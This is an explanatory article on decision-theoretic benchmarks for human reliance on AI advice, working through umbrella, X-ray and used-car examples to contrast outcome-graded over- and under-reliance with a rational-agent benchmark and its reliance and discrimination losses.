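# Decision-theoretic benchmarks for relying on AI recommendations

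## What is a benchmark for relying on AI advice?

A benchmark for relying on AI advice is a standard for judging how well a person uses recommendations from an artificial intelligence (AI) system when the person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist may see a model's reading of a chest X-ray before writing the diagnosis, or a moderator may see a model's estimate that a video is a deepfake before deciding whether to take it down. Each can follow the recommendation, ignore it, or put some effort into checking it first. A decision-theoretic benchmark compares the person's average performance over many cases with that of a rational agent who has the same information, payoffs and costs.

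According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), people usually leave the final decision to a human because they hope for complementary performance, where the human and AI together do better than either would alone. However, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found that human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of their two members.

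A result like that is hard to interpret on its own. If the humans knew nothing that the AI had missed, even a perfect reasoner in their position could only have matched the AI. The same result means that the team wasted valuable information if the humans knew a great deal more. Telling these cases apart requires a benchmark, which measures how well anyone in their position could have done.

### The parts of a decision problem

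The method is easiest to see in a decision that involves no AI at all. Somebody is leaving the house and has to choose whether to take an umbrella. Guo and colleagues use this example in their 2025 paper, with the following payoffs:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | −100 | 0 |
| Carry the umbrella | 0 | −50 |

The *state* is the fact that affects the result and that the person is unsure of. Here it is the weather, $\omega \in \{\text{rain}, \text{dry}\}$. The *action* is what the person chooses, $a \in \{\text{carry}, \text{leave}\}$. The *payoff* $S(a, \omega)$ is the number assigned to an action given the state. For example, $S(\text{leave}, \text{rain}) = -100$. Experimenters usually call the payoff function a scoring rule.

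A *signal*, $v$, is anything the person sees that bears on the state. For the walker, it might be a forecast. For somebody with an AI assistant, it includes the details of the case, the AI's recommendation and stated confidence, and the person's own first judgment. That judgment counts as a signal because it can inform the choice of action just as a forecast can. A radiologist's hunch, for example, coincides with disease more often than it would by chance.

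The *prior*, $p(\omega)$, is the probability of each state before any signal arrives. The *posterior* is the probability of each state after signal $v$ arrives. Bayes' rule gives it as $p(\omega \mid v) = p(v, \omega)/p(v)$, which is the probability that the signal and state occur together divided by the probability of the signal. The *expected payoff* of action $a$ is its average payoff, with each state weighted by its probability, $\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,S(a, \omega)$.

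The *rational agent* is an imagined decision-maker who knows how often each signal $v$ occurs with each state $\omega$, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the action $a$ with the highest expected payoff $S(a, \omega)$: $a^*(v) = \arg\max_a \sum_\omega p(\omega \mid v)\,S(a, \omega)$.

For the umbrella this comes down to a single threshold. Write $p$ for the chance of rain. Leaving the umbrella at home costs 100 whenever it rains, so its expected payoff is $-100p$. Carrying it costs 50 whenever it stays dry, so its expected payoff is $-50(1-p)$. Carrying is better when

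$$50(1-p) < 100p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The agent should carry the umbrella if the chance of rain exceeds one third, even if rain is less likely than not, because getting soaked is twice as bad as carrying an umbrella needlessly. In any problem with two states and two actions where the right action incurs no loss, the threshold is the loss from the needless precaution divided by the sum of the losses from the two errors, here 50/150.

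### What a forecast is worth

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. An agent who knows only this has an expected payoff of −30 from leaving the umbrella at home and −35 from carrying it, so the agent leaves it at home every day.

Now add a forecast with two possible values. The forecast is "rain" on 40% of days, and on those days the chance of rain is 60%. It is "dry" on the other 60%, and then the chance of rain is 10%. Over a hundred typical days the combinations come out like this:

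| | Rain falls | Stays dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "rain" | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Forecast "dry" | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The posteriors come straight from the rows: 24 out of 40 is 60%, and 6 out of 60 is 10%. One lies above the threshold of one third and the other below it, so the agent carries the umbrella after a "rain" forecast and leaves it after a "dry" one. Carrying has an expected payoff of −50 × 0.4 = −20. Leaving has one of −100 × 0.1 = −10. Weighted by how often each forecast occurs, the total is

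$$0.4 \times (-20) + 0.6 \times (-10) = -14.$$

The forecast raises the expected payoff from −30 to −14, a gain of 16. This gain is the *value of information*, the increase in a rational agent's expected payoff from seeing a signal before acting.

The 16 is a daily average. On each of 16 days in a hundred, the forecast is "rain" but the weather stays dry, and the agent loses 50 by carrying an umbrella it would have left at home without the forecast, even though it used the forecast correctly. On 6 days it gets wet with or without the forecast. The gain comes from the 24 days on which the agent avoids getting wet because of the forecast.

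An informative signal can still have no value for a particular decision. Suppose a barometer's readings only ever put the chance of rain at 25% or 32%. The agent learns something about the weather, but both chances are below the one-third threshold for taking an umbrella, so the agent leaves it at home either way. If carrying an umbrella needlessly were slightly less inconvenient, the threshold could fall between 25% and 32%, and the same barometer would be valuable. The value of a signal therefore depends on both the signal and the decision problem.

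*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives a second, less contrived weather example with this feature. Someone must decide whether to salt a parking lot overnight. The payoff is −100 for leaving it unsalted in a freeze and −10 for salting it needlessly, so salting is the better choice once the chance of freezing passes roughly one in ten. The forecast low is always 5°C, but the uncertainty around it varies from night to night, so the chance of freezing ranges from under 1% to almost 16%. A chart that shows only the expected low looks the same every night, so the agent can do no better than never salting, which has an expected payoff of −7.96. A chart that also shows the spread lets the agent salt on the riskier nights and raises the expected payoff to −5.69. However carefully someone read the first chart, they could not expect to do better than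 −7.96 with it.

### Three reference points

Wu and colleagues designed their framework for experiments on charts, and the 2024 reliance framework applies it to AI advice. Both use a scale with three reference points.

The lowest benchmark is normally the *rational baseline*, the rational agent's expected payoff without the case-by-case signal. In the umbrella problem it is −30. The agent still knows the prior and the payoffs, so this baseline is more demanding than random guessing. Wu and colleagues defend this choice because a participant who never looks at the chart can still beat a random guesser by picking a sensible fixed action, so beating the guesser does not show that the participant looked at the chart. When the only decision is whether to follow the AI or one's own first judgment, the corresponding baseline in Guo and colleagues' framework is the better of always following the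 AI and always following the human.

The *rational benchmark* is the upper benchmark. It is a rational agent's expected payoff with the signal, which is −14 in the umbrella example. Nobody who sees the same forecast can have a higher expected payoff, though actual payoffs can exceed it by chance over a week or in a small experiment. The benchmark is well below the payoff of 0 that a person with perfect foresight would get, so measuring people against perfect foresight would make even flawless use of the forecast look like repeated error.

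The third mark is what the person actually did, scored with the same payoffs. A cautious walker who carries the umbrella after every "rain" forecast and half of the "dry" ones has an expected payoff of −24.5. This is 5.5 above the baseline, or about a third of the 16 points available from using the forecast. Reporting results as a share of the value of information lets us compare people across tasks whose raw scores aren't directly comparable.

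As Wu and colleagues point out, a score above the baseline shows that the person got useful information from the signal, but a score below it is not enough to tell whether they did. If the same walker becomes more anxious and takes the umbrella after four out of five "dry" forecasts, the expected payoff drops to −30.8. This is slightly worse than the payoff of an agent with no forecast, even though the forecast still affects the walker's choices.

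With AI advice, the reliance level is another quantity to compare. It is the share of human-AI disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI. The rational agent's reliance level is the appropriate one for the decision problem.

### Where the ideas come from

The rational agent comes from statistical decision theory, and in particular from Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954). Savage started with states of the world, acts and consequences, and derived personal probability and utility from seven postulates about consistent preference among acts. Economists adopted the result. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage*, a rational agent in an economic model is now one who maximises subjective expected utility and revises beliefs by Bayes's rule.

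The agent in a reliance benchmark must meet a stricter standard than Savage's. Savage's probabilities are personal, so two people can rationally hold different ones. Someone who has no forecast and believes it rains on half of all days is consistent in carrying an umbrella every day. But they will average −35 and fall below the baseline, because the benchmark uses the actual frequencies of rain. The loss is computed the same way whether or not the person can be blamed for not knowing those frequencies.

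*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) also objects to the theory itself. It notes that people often violate Savage's postulates, and argues that the case for treating them as norms relies on assumptions that empirical research has refuted. I think this does less damage to the benchmark than to Savage's larger project. Wu and colleagues don't need to claim that people reason like the agent, or even that they should. Once the payoffs and frequencies are fixed, it follows by arithmetic that no use of the forecast averages better than −14. One can still dispute whether the payoffs are the ones the person really cares about.

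The comparison of signals goes back to Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, where an "experiment" is any source of data whose behaviour depends on the state. Blackwell studied when one source is more informative than another for every decision problem. In the modern wording of QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, this means that every Bayesian decision-maker can do at least as well with the first source as with the second. An equivalent, purely statistical condition is that one can produce the second signal from the first by adding random noise. Blackwell's 1951 paper proved the equivalence for two states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with a proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes and removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

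Guo and colleagues treat an explanation of an AI recommendation as a garbled version of information the rational agent already has, namely the case details and the recommendation. Under that assumption, the theorem implies that an explanation cannot change the agent's decisions or the benchmark. A good explanation may still help a real person get closer to the benchmark.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, showed how to value information in two papers from the 1960s, reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity, and defined the value of clairvoyance as the expected profit with the revelation minus the expected profit without it. In his example, a company bidding for a contract is unsure of both its own costs and the lowest rival bid. Its expected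 profit is 27/96 without the clairvoyant, 28/96 if it learns its own costs, and 54/96 if it learns the rival bid, so learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as learning its costs. In the umbrella example, clairvoyance is worth 30, and the forecast is worth a little over half of that.

### Finding out more is also a choice

Howard wanted to put a value on information because, without knowing what it is worth to reduce an uncertainty, one has no basis for deciding how much to spend on reducing it. The same applies to checking an AI recommendation, which takes time and attention. A full benchmark therefore has to cover how much to find out as well as what to decide afterwards.

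Suppose the walker can check a live rain radar that shows for certain whether it will rain, and that the effort of checking it lowers the payoff by 15. After a "rain" forecast, the walker expects to lose 20 from not knowing the weather, so checking the radar raises the expected payoff by 5. After a "dry" forecast, the expected loss is only 10, so checking would lower the expected payoff by 5. The best plan is to check the radar after a "rain" forecast and to leave the umbrella at home without checking after a "dry" one.

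| Plan | Gross payoff | Cost of checking | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | −14 | 0 | −14 |
| Check after "rain" forecasts only | −6 | 6 | −12 |
| Always check | 0 | 15 | −15 |

The gross payoff counts only the final decision, while the net payoff also subtracts the effort of reaching it. The person who always checks has a perfect gross payoff but a lower net payoff than someone who never checks. Checking AI advice is worth the effort only when the probability of error is above a cut-off called the checking threshold.

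The radar also reduces the value of the forecast from 16 to 3. Without a forecast, the agent's best plan is now to check the radar every day, for a net payoff of −15. With the forecast, the net payoff is −12. The forecast adds less because a reliable radar check at this price already provides most of the same benefit.

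## Why not judge reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right?

Most experiments on AI advice judge people by whether each recommendation was correct and what they did with it, rather than by comparing them with a rational agent. On the usual definition, people rely on an AI appropriately when they accept its correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) call this "outcome-graded" reliance, because nobody can apply the definition until the outcome is known.

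Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used the definition largely unchanged. Another ten used a 2023 refinement that considers only cases where exactly one of the two, the person's first judgment or the AI's advice, was right. It counts how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep their own correct judgment when the advice is wrong. The refinement helps because someone who accepts advice they already agreed with may not be relying on it. The other two measured whether the AI's influence on the final decision helped or harmed. All three approaches still classify a decision by comparing it with the correct answer.

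### The case for the outcome measure

The basic version of this approach needs only the AI's recommendation, the final decision and the correct answer. Researchers don't have to estimate how signals and states are related, which is the hard part of calculating a rational benchmark, or collect the person's first judgment. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, regard not needing a first judgment as an advantage, because many real decisions include no independent human judgment before the AI's advice arrives, and asking for one can anchor the final answer.

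The measure also reveals things that accuracy alone conceals. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always produces the right one, so

$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{correct advice followed} + \text{wrong advice rejected},$$

with both terms as shares of all cases. Suppose an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows it in 7. If those are the 7 correct recommendations, the person scores 100%. If the person follows all 3 wrong recommendations and only 4 of the correct ones, the score is 40%. The amount of reliance is the same, and the whole difference comes from which recommendations the person followed.

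An earlier paper by Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, works out what to expect from people who can't tell good advice from bad. If the AI is right with probability $q$ and such a person follows a share $A$ of its recommendations, their expected accuracy is

$$qA + (1-q)(1-A).$$

For the AI above, with $A = 70\%$, the formula gives 58%. The result rises with $A$ whenever the AI is right more than half the time, so people can become more accurate simply by agreeing more often.

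Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations for the same AI, which is right 70% of the time. Without an explanation, people follow a random half of the recommendations and make the right decision 50% of the time. With the first explanation, they follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, and their accuracy rises to 60%. With the second, they follow 90% and reach the same accuracy, but every recommendation they reject is correct. Judged by accuracy alone, the explanations are equally good, although the second leaves people worse at choosing which recommendations to follow than if they chose at random.

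### Good advice that turns out wrong

Judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right becomes a problem when a person can't know whether the advice is right. The umbrella forecast is wrong on 22 days in 100, 16 when it predicts rain and 6 when it predicts dry weather. Someone who uses the forecast perfectly follows it every day, but would be counted as over-relying on it on those 22 days.

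Compare this person with someone who ignores the forecast and never carries an umbrella:

| Days in a hundred | Uses the forecast perfectly | Never carries an umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast followed | 78 | 54 |
| Correct forecast rejected | 0 | 24 |
| Wrong forecast followed | 22 | 6 |
| Wrong forecast rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Expected payoff | −14 | −30 |

Many studies report over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept. By this measure, the perfect user has an over-reliance rate of 100%, and the person who never looks at the forecast has a rate of 27%. Reporting under-reliance as well helps, because it shows that the person who ignores the forecast rejects 24 correct ones, but the perfect user still appears to have a serious problem that better judgment could fix. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025)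 makes the same point with the example of someone who brings an umbrella on a day when it doesn't rain. It argues that researchers should ask whether bringing the umbrella maximised the expected payoff.

More data would not solve this. Over ten thousand days, the perfect user would still follow a wrong forecast on about 22% of them, because the forecast is wrong that often and the user can't tell on which days. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applications with identical details and the same recommendation to lend, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome definition, the loan officer should have followed the AI in one case and rejected it in the other, despite having no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld propose judging the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate if people follow the AI when they should expect it to do better than they would. Guo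 and colleagues name this as the idea closest to their own and turn it into a formal definition based on the rational agent's choices.

How much this objection matters depends on the task. Fok and Weld also discuss an AI that claims a maze has a way out and highlights the path. Anyone can trace the path to see whether it crosses a wall, so it's fair to say that a person who accepts an impossible path has over-relied on the AI, at least if tracing the path was worth the effort. A prediction about whether a defendant will be re-arrested can't be checked this way, because much of what decides the outcome hasn't happened yet.

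### Wrong beliefs and wrong choices

Guo and colleagues separately object that the outcome definition merges two steps. To use advice well, a person has to form a correct belief about how likely the AI is to be right, and then make the best choice given that belief. This objection would apply even if people could see every relevant fact.

Two people carry an umbrella every day, whatever the forecast. One wrongly believes that it rains after 40% of "dry" forecasts, which is above the one-third threshold, so carrying the umbrella is the right choice given that belief. The other knows the true figure is 10% but carries the umbrella out of habit. Over a hundred days, both follow 16 wrong forecasts and reject 54 correct ones, so they get the same score if we judge reliance by whether the forecast was right. The first person needs to know the forecast's track record, but the second already knows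 it and might need a better reason to pay attention. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that publishing an AI's accuracy could correct mistaken beliefs, while stronger incentives or a prompt to think before answering could help people who aren't using what they know.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that had analysed each car's photographs and specifications. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. When these two verdicts matched, seeing them made people more likely to accept the overall verdict. But the match was no evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the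 time whether or not the two matched.

In many other settings, agreement between two sources is a sign of accuracy. A participant who assumed so here was wrong about this set of cars, but may have chosen sensibly given that belief. Another participant may have found the matching verdicts persuasive without thinking about accuracy. Counting the errors each participant accepted doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

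### Near-ties and glaring errors

Guo and colleagues also object that the definition is binary. Whenever a person follows the AI and it turns out to be wrong, that counts as one case of over-reliance. The count is the same whether the person ignored excellent grounds for trusting their own judgment or the choice hardly mattered because the AI and the person were about equally likely to be right.

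In the umbrella example, two people can each reject a correct "dry" forecast, yet one gives up about 24 times as much expected payoff as the other. If the chance of rain is 32%, leaving the umbrella has an expected payoff of −32 and carrying it has one of −34, so rejecting the forecast loses 2 points on average. If the chance of rain is 1%, the expected payoffs are −1 and −49.5, so rejecting the forecast loses 48.5 points on average.

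A related problem is that when there are many possible answers, rejecting wrong advice no longer guarantees a right decision. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let them tell when it is wrong. They accept its correct answers and otherwise decide for themselves. The AI raises Avery's accuracy from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Both have essentially perfect reliance by the outcome definition, even though Blake is wrong far more often than Avery.

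### How a team can look both over- and under-reliant

Together, these problems produce a contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in published research. When a human-AI team does worse than the AI alone, the natural conclusion is that people should have followed the AI more. Yet several research groups found that such teams lost accuracy mainly by accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition calls over-reliance.

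An invented example shows how both can be true. Out of 100 cases, the AI is right in 70:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows | 55 | 20 |
| Person rejects | 15 | 10 |

The team gets 65 cases right, 5 fewer than the AI alone. The gap comes entirely from the recommendations people rejected (the bottom row), of which 15 were correct and only 10 were wrong. In general, when there are two possible answers, a team does worse than its AI exactly when it rejects more correct recommendations than wrong ones. But the team's 35 errors consist of the 15 correct recommendations it rejected and the 20 wrong ones it accepted, so most of them count as over-reliance.

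Someone who reads these results as over-reliance might tell people to trust the AI less. If people responded by rejecting more recommendations indiscriminately, they would do worse, because 55 of the 75 recommendations they currently follow are correct. Following every recommendation would raise their score from 65 to 70, but it would also raise measured over-reliance, because they would accept 30 wrong recommendations instead of 20.

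A third possibility, which neither label captures, is that people reject about the right number of recommendations but choose poorly which ones to reject. If they still rejected 25 but picked only wrong recommendations, they would get 95 cases right. We need the benchmark to determine whether anyone could have picked those 25 from the available information.

The used-car experiment poses a similar puzzle. Participants who saw only the overall verdict were 61.8% accurate, compared with 75% for the AI. They wrongly rejected 24.2% of all recommendations and rightly rejected only 10.9%, so they seem to have followed the AI too little. But they also accepted about 56% of its wrong recommendations, while rejecting 32% of its correct ones. Under-reliance caused more errors in total, even though over-reliance had the higher error rate, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

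### What the outcome measure is still good for

Outcome counts are still useful. A hospital needs to know how many wrong readings get past its radiologists, whether or not anyone could have caught them. Researchers can also use the counts to compare two interfaces if they assign people at random and show both groups the same kinds of cases with the same advice. Unavoidable errors are then about equally common in both groups, so they can't explain a difference in the counts.

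Mishra and colleagues designed their experiment for this kind of comparison. They showed 60 people each of four interfaces and drew the cars from the same pool:

| What participants saw | Final accuracy | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
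| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

The last interface raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points over the first. On the experiment's main measure, which equates appropriate reliance with a correct final decision, this is an improvement in appropriate reliance. But people may just have become more willing to accept advice, since the other two columns show that they accepted more of both the correct and the wrong advice. The fall in rejected wrong advice across the four groups could be due to chance, but better judgment would have produced a rise, and there was no sign of one.

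The formula for people who can't tell good advice from bad gives an estimate of how much of the gain came from agreeing with the AI more often. Participants followed 64.9% of all recommendations with the first interface and 74.1% with the last. If the AI is right 75% of the time, following an extra 9.2% of recommendations at random adds 4.6 points of accuracy. That leaves about half a point of the 5.1-point gain to be explained by anything else. Mishra and colleagues also conclude from the overall pattern that the richer interfaces made people follow the AI more without helping them see when it was wrong.

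Such a comparison is harder to interpret if one interface gives people useful information that the other lacks, because the best achievable score then differs too. Even without that difference, the comparison can't show how well any of the four groups did. Following every recommendation would have scored 75%, so all four did worse than a rule that requires no knowledge of cars. Judging them against that rule already adds a baseline, and the outcome counts alone don't show the best score the groups could have achieved.

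That limit would be 75% if the photographs and specifications contained no clues to the AI's mistakes, and at least 87.5% if a careful buyer could have caught half of those mistakes without rejecting any good advice.

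## How is the best achievable reliance calculated?

To calculate the best achievable reliance, Guo and colleagues (2024) replace the original task, such as diagnosing an X-ray or pricing a car, with a simpler one. In their framework, a rational agent sees the person's answer and the AI's answer and chooses between them.

### Choosing between two recommendations

The framework has a human recommender, an AI recommender and a decision-maker who picks which of them to follow. One person can be both the human recommender and the decision-maker. Guo and colleagues assume that people answer on their own before they see the AI's recommendation, and that they consult it before making a final decision.

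Write $y$ for the correct answer, $y^H$ for the person's first answer and $y^{AI}$ for the AI's recommendation. The original task and the simpler choice then compare as follows:

| | Original task | Derived choice |
|---|---|---|
| State | $y$ | $y$, $y^H$ and $y^{AI}$ |
| Action | Any possible answer | Follow the human or follow the AI |
| Signal | Case details, AI recommendation, any explanation | The same, plus the person's first answer |
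| Payoff | $S(a, y)$ | $S(y^H, y)$ or $S(y^{AI}, y)$ |

With $a$ for the final decision, the reliance level is

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^H].$$

The definition leaves out cases where the two agree, because following either one then gives the same result.

The rational baseline is the higher of the two recommenders' expected payoffs:

$$R_\varnothing = \max\{\mathbf{E}[S(y^H, y)],\ \mathbf{E}[S(y^{AI}, y)]\}.$$

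The rational benchmark, $R$, is the agent's expected payoff when it follows whichever recommendation has the higher expected payoff given the signal. The gap between benchmark and baseline, $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$, is the most anyone could gain by using the signal to choose between the recommendations instead of always following the better recommender. Guo and colleagues call this gap the value of rational complementation. A person over-relies if their reliance level is above the agent's, $\gamma^r$, and under-relies if it is below.

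### A hundred disagreements

Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether X-rays show a disease, and they disagree about 100 of them. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one of the two is right each time. A correct final decision earns one point. The AI does well on sharp images, less well on blurred ones, and badly when the patient has a metal implant:

| Image | Disagreements | AI right | Doctor right | Better choice |
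|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 40 | 36 (90%) | 4 | AI |
| Blurred | 30 | 18 (60%) | 12 | AI |
| Implant | 30 | 6 (20%) | 24 | Doctor |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 | |

Always following the AI scores 60 and always following the doctor scores 40, so the baseline is 60. The rational agent follows the AI on sharp and blurred images and follows the doctor on implant images, which scores 36 + 18 + 24 = 78. The benchmark is therefore 78, and the gap between it and the baseline is 18. The agent follows the AI in 70 of the 100 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 70%.

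X-rays on which the doctor and the AI agree would add the same number of points to every score, so they wouldn't change the gap.

The gap exists because the signal shows when the doctor is the better choice. A different AI might also disagree with the doctor 100 times but be right 62% of the time on every kind of image. The baseline would then rise to 62 and the benchmark would fall to 62, because the type of image would no longer help the agent choose. The best possible team would be worse even though the AI is more accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that what usually matters for AI assistance is the joint value of the human's and the AI's information when someone uses both optimally, rather than the value of the AI's information alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly finds, in a mathematical model where the signal is the AI's stated confidence,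 that a less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply.

### Splitting the loss

Suppose a doctor follows the AI in 80% of disagreements on every kind of image. The doctor decides correctly in 80% of the 60 cases where the AI is right and 20% of the 40 where it is wrong, for a score of 48 + 8 = 56. This is 22 points below the benchmark.

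To find out how much of that comes from following the AI too often, Guo and colleagues calculate the mis-reliant rational benchmark, $R^m$, which is the best score available at the doctor's own reliance level. The agent must follow the AI in 80 cases but can choose which ones. It ranks the cases by how much better it expects the AI to do than the doctor, and follows the AI on the top 80. Sharp images come first, with an expected advantage of 0.8 points each, then blurred ones with 0.2. Those two groups contain only 70 cases, so the agent must also follow the AI on 10 implant images, and it loses an expected 0.6 points on each. Its score is 78 − 6 = 72.

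Writing $B$ for the person's actual performance, the two losses are

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}.$$

The doctor's reliance loss is 6 points out of 18, or 0.33, and their discrimination loss is 16 out of 18, or 0.89. The two losses add up to more than 1 because the doctor does worse than the baseline.

The same calculation at other reliance levels shows how the two losses behave:

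| Reliance level | Best possible score | Score if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 40% | 72 | 48 |
| 70% | 78 | 54 |
| 80% | 72 | 56 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 |

A reliance level of 40% loses as many points as one of 80%, although it is three times as far from the appropriate level of 70%. The AI is only slightly better than the doctor on blurred images, so failing to follow it there loses few points. Guo and colleagues therefore measure reliance loss in points instead of by distance from the appropriate level. In their extreme example, both recommenders are uninformative, so every reliance level does equally badly, however far it is from the "right" one.

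The last column shows how someone can rely on the AI too much and still do worse than the AI alone. Our doctor in effect chooses at random when to rely on the AI, so their score rises with reliance. If they cut their reliance to the appropriate 70% without getting better at telling the images apart, their score would fall from 56 to 54. Their 6-point reliance loss would disappear, but their discrimination loss would grow from 16 points to 24. Correcting the reliance level would gain the full 6 points only if the doctor already chose perfectly at their current level.

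The two losses also don't separate wrong beliefs from wrong choices, one of the flaws Guo and colleagues criticized in the outcome definition. One doctor might believe that the AI is usually right about implant images. Another might know that it is usually wrong but follow it anyway to avoid justifying an override. If they both follow the AI every time, each scores 60, with a reliance loss of 18 points and no discrimination loss.

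Averages across people can also hide reliance loss. If one doctor follows the AI in 40% of disagreements and another follows it in all of them, they average 70%. But the best possible scores at those two levels are 72 and 60, which average 66, or 12 points below the benchmark. Guo and colleagues avoid this by constraining the agent to each participant's reliance level separately.

Dividing by the gap gives unstable results when the gap is small. If a perfect chooser could gain only one point over the AI, a person two points below the benchmark would have losses that add up to 2 after the division, even though very little was at stake. It helps to report the losses in points as well.

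### A related split from signal detection theory

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate similar problems with signal detection theory, a method for distinguishing how well people can tell two things apart from how inclined they are to give one of the two responses. They take cases where a person disagrees with the AI and measure how often the person switches to it when it is right (the hit rate, HR) and when it is wrong (the false alarm rate, FAR). The standard formulas then give

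$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FAR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FAR})],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a negative $c$ means a general tendency to accept advice.

The doctor who follows 80% of all recommendations, whether correct or wrong, has a $d'$ of 0 and a $c$ of −0.84, which means they can't tell good advice from bad and accept most of both. The rational agent follows 54 of the 60 correct recommendations and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.5. A perfect judge would have an infinite $d'$, but nobody could achieve that from the image type alone.

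Across ten datasets, on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, Berger and colleagues estimate that people switched to correct advice only 34% of the time when they disagreed with it. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. On these averages, people got 17 or 18 of the 34 right, while always switching would have gotten about 21 right. Berger and colleagues conclude that people used the advice too little and were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

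Their measure requires no model of the case details, so it is much easier to calculate than the rational benchmark. But like other outcome measures, it can't show how much better anyone could have done with the same information, because that requires an estimate of $R$.

### Estimating the benchmark from an experiment

In the X-ray example, the agent knew the true frequencies. Researchers have to estimate them, and Guo and colleagues use an imagined experiment on re-arrest predictions to explain how. Two hundred people each judge 20 defendants without help, then judge the same 20 again with an AI's recommendation, and earn 50 cents for each correct final decision. Each of the resulting 4,000 observations includes the defendant's profile, the first answer, the recommendation and its explanation, the final decision, and whether police re-arrested the defendant.

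Most of the quantities are easy to calculate from these data. For the baseline, researchers score everyone's first answers and all the AI's recommendations, and take the higher average. They estimate $B$ with the average payoff of the final decisions. Once they have estimated the AI's expected advantage in each case, they can also calculate $R^m$ by ranking each participant's 20 cases.

The benchmark is harder to calculate because it depends on how likely each recommender is to be right given each signal. If the signal has only a few possible values, as with the three kinds of X-ray, researchers can count how often each recommender was right for each value and choose the more accurate recommender. But if the signal includes a photograph or a page of text, every signal may be unique, so researchers can't count how often the AI is right for each one.

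Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. For the upper bound, they treat the observed data as the true distribution. When every signal is unique, the agent knows each one's outcome, so it follows whichever recommender turned out to be right. This overfits the data. On the 100 X-rays, the bound would be 100, although nobody could expect to score more than 78. Using this bound would mean judging people against perfect hindsight, which the framework was meant to avoid.

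For the lower bound, Guo and colleagues group similar signals, for example with the k-means clustering algorithm, and treat each group as a single signal. A rational agent who sees the full signal could ignore the differences within a group, so its expected payoff can't be lower than if it saw only the group. Using more groups brings the estimate closer to the benchmark, but if the groups are too small, the overfitting returns. They therefore use cross-validation, forming the groups and choosing the best action for each with part of the data, then scoring those actions on the rest. They pick a number of groups that gives a high score without a large drop between the two parts.

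Both bounds are easy to work out for the 100 X-rays. Suppose that in one analysis every image counts as unique, and in another the clustering fails to separate blurred images from implant images. The doctor still follows the AI in 80% of each group and scores 56:

| | True frequencies | Every image unique | Blurred and implant merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 78 | 100 | 72 |
| Appropriate reliance level | 70% | 60% | 40% |
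| Best score at 80% reliance | 72 | 80 | 64 |
| Reliance loss in points | 6 | 20 | 8 |
| Discrimination loss in points | 16 | 24 | 8 |

The true benchmark lies between the two estimates, as it should, and so does the total loss of 22. However, both analyses overestimate the reliance loss, because the two methods bound the benchmark but not each part of the loss. In this example, a researcher who used the merged groups would conclude that reliance and discrimination mattered equally, although discrimination accounts for almost three quarters of the loss.

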